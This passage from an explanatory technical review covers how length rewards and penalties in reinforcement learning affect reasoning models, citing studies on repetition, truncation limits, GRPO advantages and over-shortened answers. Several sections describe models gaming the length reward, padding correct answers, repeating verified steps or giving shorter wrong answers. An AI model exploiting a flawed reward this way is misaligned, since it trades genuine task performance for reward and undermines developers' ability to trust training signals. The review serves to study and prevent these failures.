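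He, Zhou and colleagues also found more repetition as responses grew longer, such as the model rechecking a calculation it had already verified or writing nearly the same paragraph again. They measured repetition by counting sentences with certain keywords. They chose the keywords by reading responses from the unstable part of training, so some increase in the count was likely. The fall in completed answers is stronger evidence because it doesn't depend on the keywords.

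ADORA is much less exposed to this problem because it never gives credit to a wrong response for being long, although a padded correct answer can still pass its length test. *What Broke & Why* recommends guarding against repetition with a KL coefficient of at least 0.005, a repetition penalty and a limit on how much a response's length can add to its reward. It also recommends a separate judge that isn't used in training, because a failure of the training reward can't be detected from that reward alone. ADORA and the experiment by He, Zhou and colleagues both used a KL coefficient of 0.001, a fifth of the recommended minimum.

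Redundant text can also appear without an explicit length reward. In *Ring-Zero*, Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained a trillion-parameter base model. To encourage long reasoning, they at first summed the loss over all tokens without dividing by response length. The model learned to reason, but its responses became excessively long and often circular.

The long responses also destabilised training. The software that generated responses and the software that updated the model assigned slightly different probabilities to the same tokens, and the discrepancy built up during training on very long responses. To reset the model, Tang and colleagues took the shortest correct response to each question and had the model identify and remove redundant parts. They fine-tuned the original base model on the results, then continued reinforcement learning with sequence averaging. They changed the KL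 penalty at the same time, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the averaging rule. But the preference for length that helped a model begin to reason did cause problems later in the same project.

#### Long wrong answers

Penalising length does not reliably prevent long wrong answers. He, Zhou and colleagues also trained the three models with the sign of the length term reversed, so that training favoured shorter responses. Qwen3-4B's responses became shorter at first and then longer again. Its correct responses kept getting shorter, but its wrong ones got longer, and fewer responses reached an answer. The researchers suspect that the constant pressure to be brief damaged the model's ability to complete a solution. Sequence averaging may have contributed, because it weakens the penalty on each token of a long wrong answer.

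Filtering out long responses can also fail to shorten them. Nohara and colleagues tested Group Filtered Policy Optimization (GFPO), which trains on only some of the responses it samples. They sampled 16 responses to each question and kept the eight shortest. On two models, responses grew longer than with DAPO, which has no length penalty. They attribute this to the filter also discarding long wrong responses, so that training never discourages them. This is one failed reproduction of one version of GFPO, but the explanation is plausible because a response left out of training has no direct effect on the model.

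#### Truncation and cost

When training limits response length, long responses can leave the model with no signal from some questions, even if the extra reasoning is sound. In *DLER*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2025) gave zero reward to any response over 4,000 tokens when training the 7B model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, which had been averaging 13,241 tokens on AIME 2024. At the start of training, almost half of the questions received zero reward on all 16 responses, mostly because every response was too long. Those questions provided no signal, so the model learned mainly from easier questions that it could already solve briefly.

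Under ordinary GRPO, accuracy on AIME 2024 kept falling as responses shortened. Dividing by the standard deviation of the whole batch, instead of each group's own, raised accuracy by about three points at a similar length. This change reduces the relative weight of groups with one success, which makes sense under a tight length limit because the lone success may just be the one response that finished within it.

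Liu, Dong and colleagues also raised the upper clipping limit and replaced groups that gave no training signal. Accuracy then recovered fully, to 55.6% compared with 55.4% before training, with answers averaging only 3,230 tokens. They conclude that the optimisation method matters more than the form of the length penalty. However, their baseline is the model before training, and reinforcement learning can improve reasoning by itself, so the same recipe with a higher length limit might have scored better.

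The time savings are large either way. On one H100 graphics processor, the average time for a response to an AIME 2024 problem fell from 93 seconds to 24. For the 1.5B model, 128 responses from the trained version took less time than one from the original. A hard limit also reduces the computation needed for training because generation stops at the limit, whereas with only a penalty, the model must finish each long response before it can be penalised.

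### Cutting answers too far

In the sweep by Nohara and colleagues, scores were low under strong penalties, which is the best evidence that answers can become too short. The loss can differ between tests. When Liu, Dong and colleagues applied a 6,000-token limit to Nemotron-8B, a stronger reasoning model, its average response length across five tests fell by 55%. Accuracy rose slightly on three of the tests and fell from 95.4% to 95.0% on MATH. On AIME 2024, where responses had shrunk most, it fell from 66.4% to 63.5%.

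The fall on AIME is less than one problem out of 30. Liu, Dong and colleagues attribute it to public training questions that were too easy for the model, rather than to the limit alone. They recovered the score by adding only the largest quarter of the weight changes, scaled down by 30%, to the original model. The combined model scored 66.7% with answers of 5,013 tokens, compared with 3,867 tokens for the fully trained model and 9,899 for the original.

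Subtracting a penalty from every response is especially risky on hard questions. Suppose all the responses to a question are wrong and have the same lengths as those in the example group (500, 600, 650, 700 and 800 tokens). With the reward that He, Zhou and colleagues used to encourage short responses, GRPO gives them advantages of +1.5, +0.5, 0, −0.5 and −1.5. These advantages depend only on length, so on questions it never solves, the model learns only to give shorter wrong answers. Training reinforces the 500-token wrong answer more strongly than plain GRPO reinforces a correct answer in the example group.

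Under this reward, Qwen3-1.7B's responses collapsed in length after about 35 training steps, and accuracy fell substantially even among the responses that gave an answer. Qwen3-8B stayed accurate. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) found that additive length terms lowered the task reward at every strength it compared, while a multiplicative version let the task reward keep rising. With a 0-or-1 reward, multiplying leaves every wrong response at zero, so a short wrong response earns no more than a long one.

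Shortening answers sometimes improved accuracy before the collapse, or in models that avoided it. He, Zhou and colleagues grouped questions by the untrained model's success rate and measured how accuracy changed with training. With the reward for short responses, accuracy rose on many questions that the model had solved 25% to 50% of the time, but changed little on the hardest ones. With the reward for long responses, accuracy rose on some questions in that middle group and fell on others. Both rewards also gave credit for correct answers, so improvement over the untrained model isn't all due to length, but the contrast between the two favours shorter responses for these models. Their responses were very long to begin with, averaging more than 11,000 tokens across four mathematics tests, and a model that starts with answers of a few hundred tokens has much less to cut.
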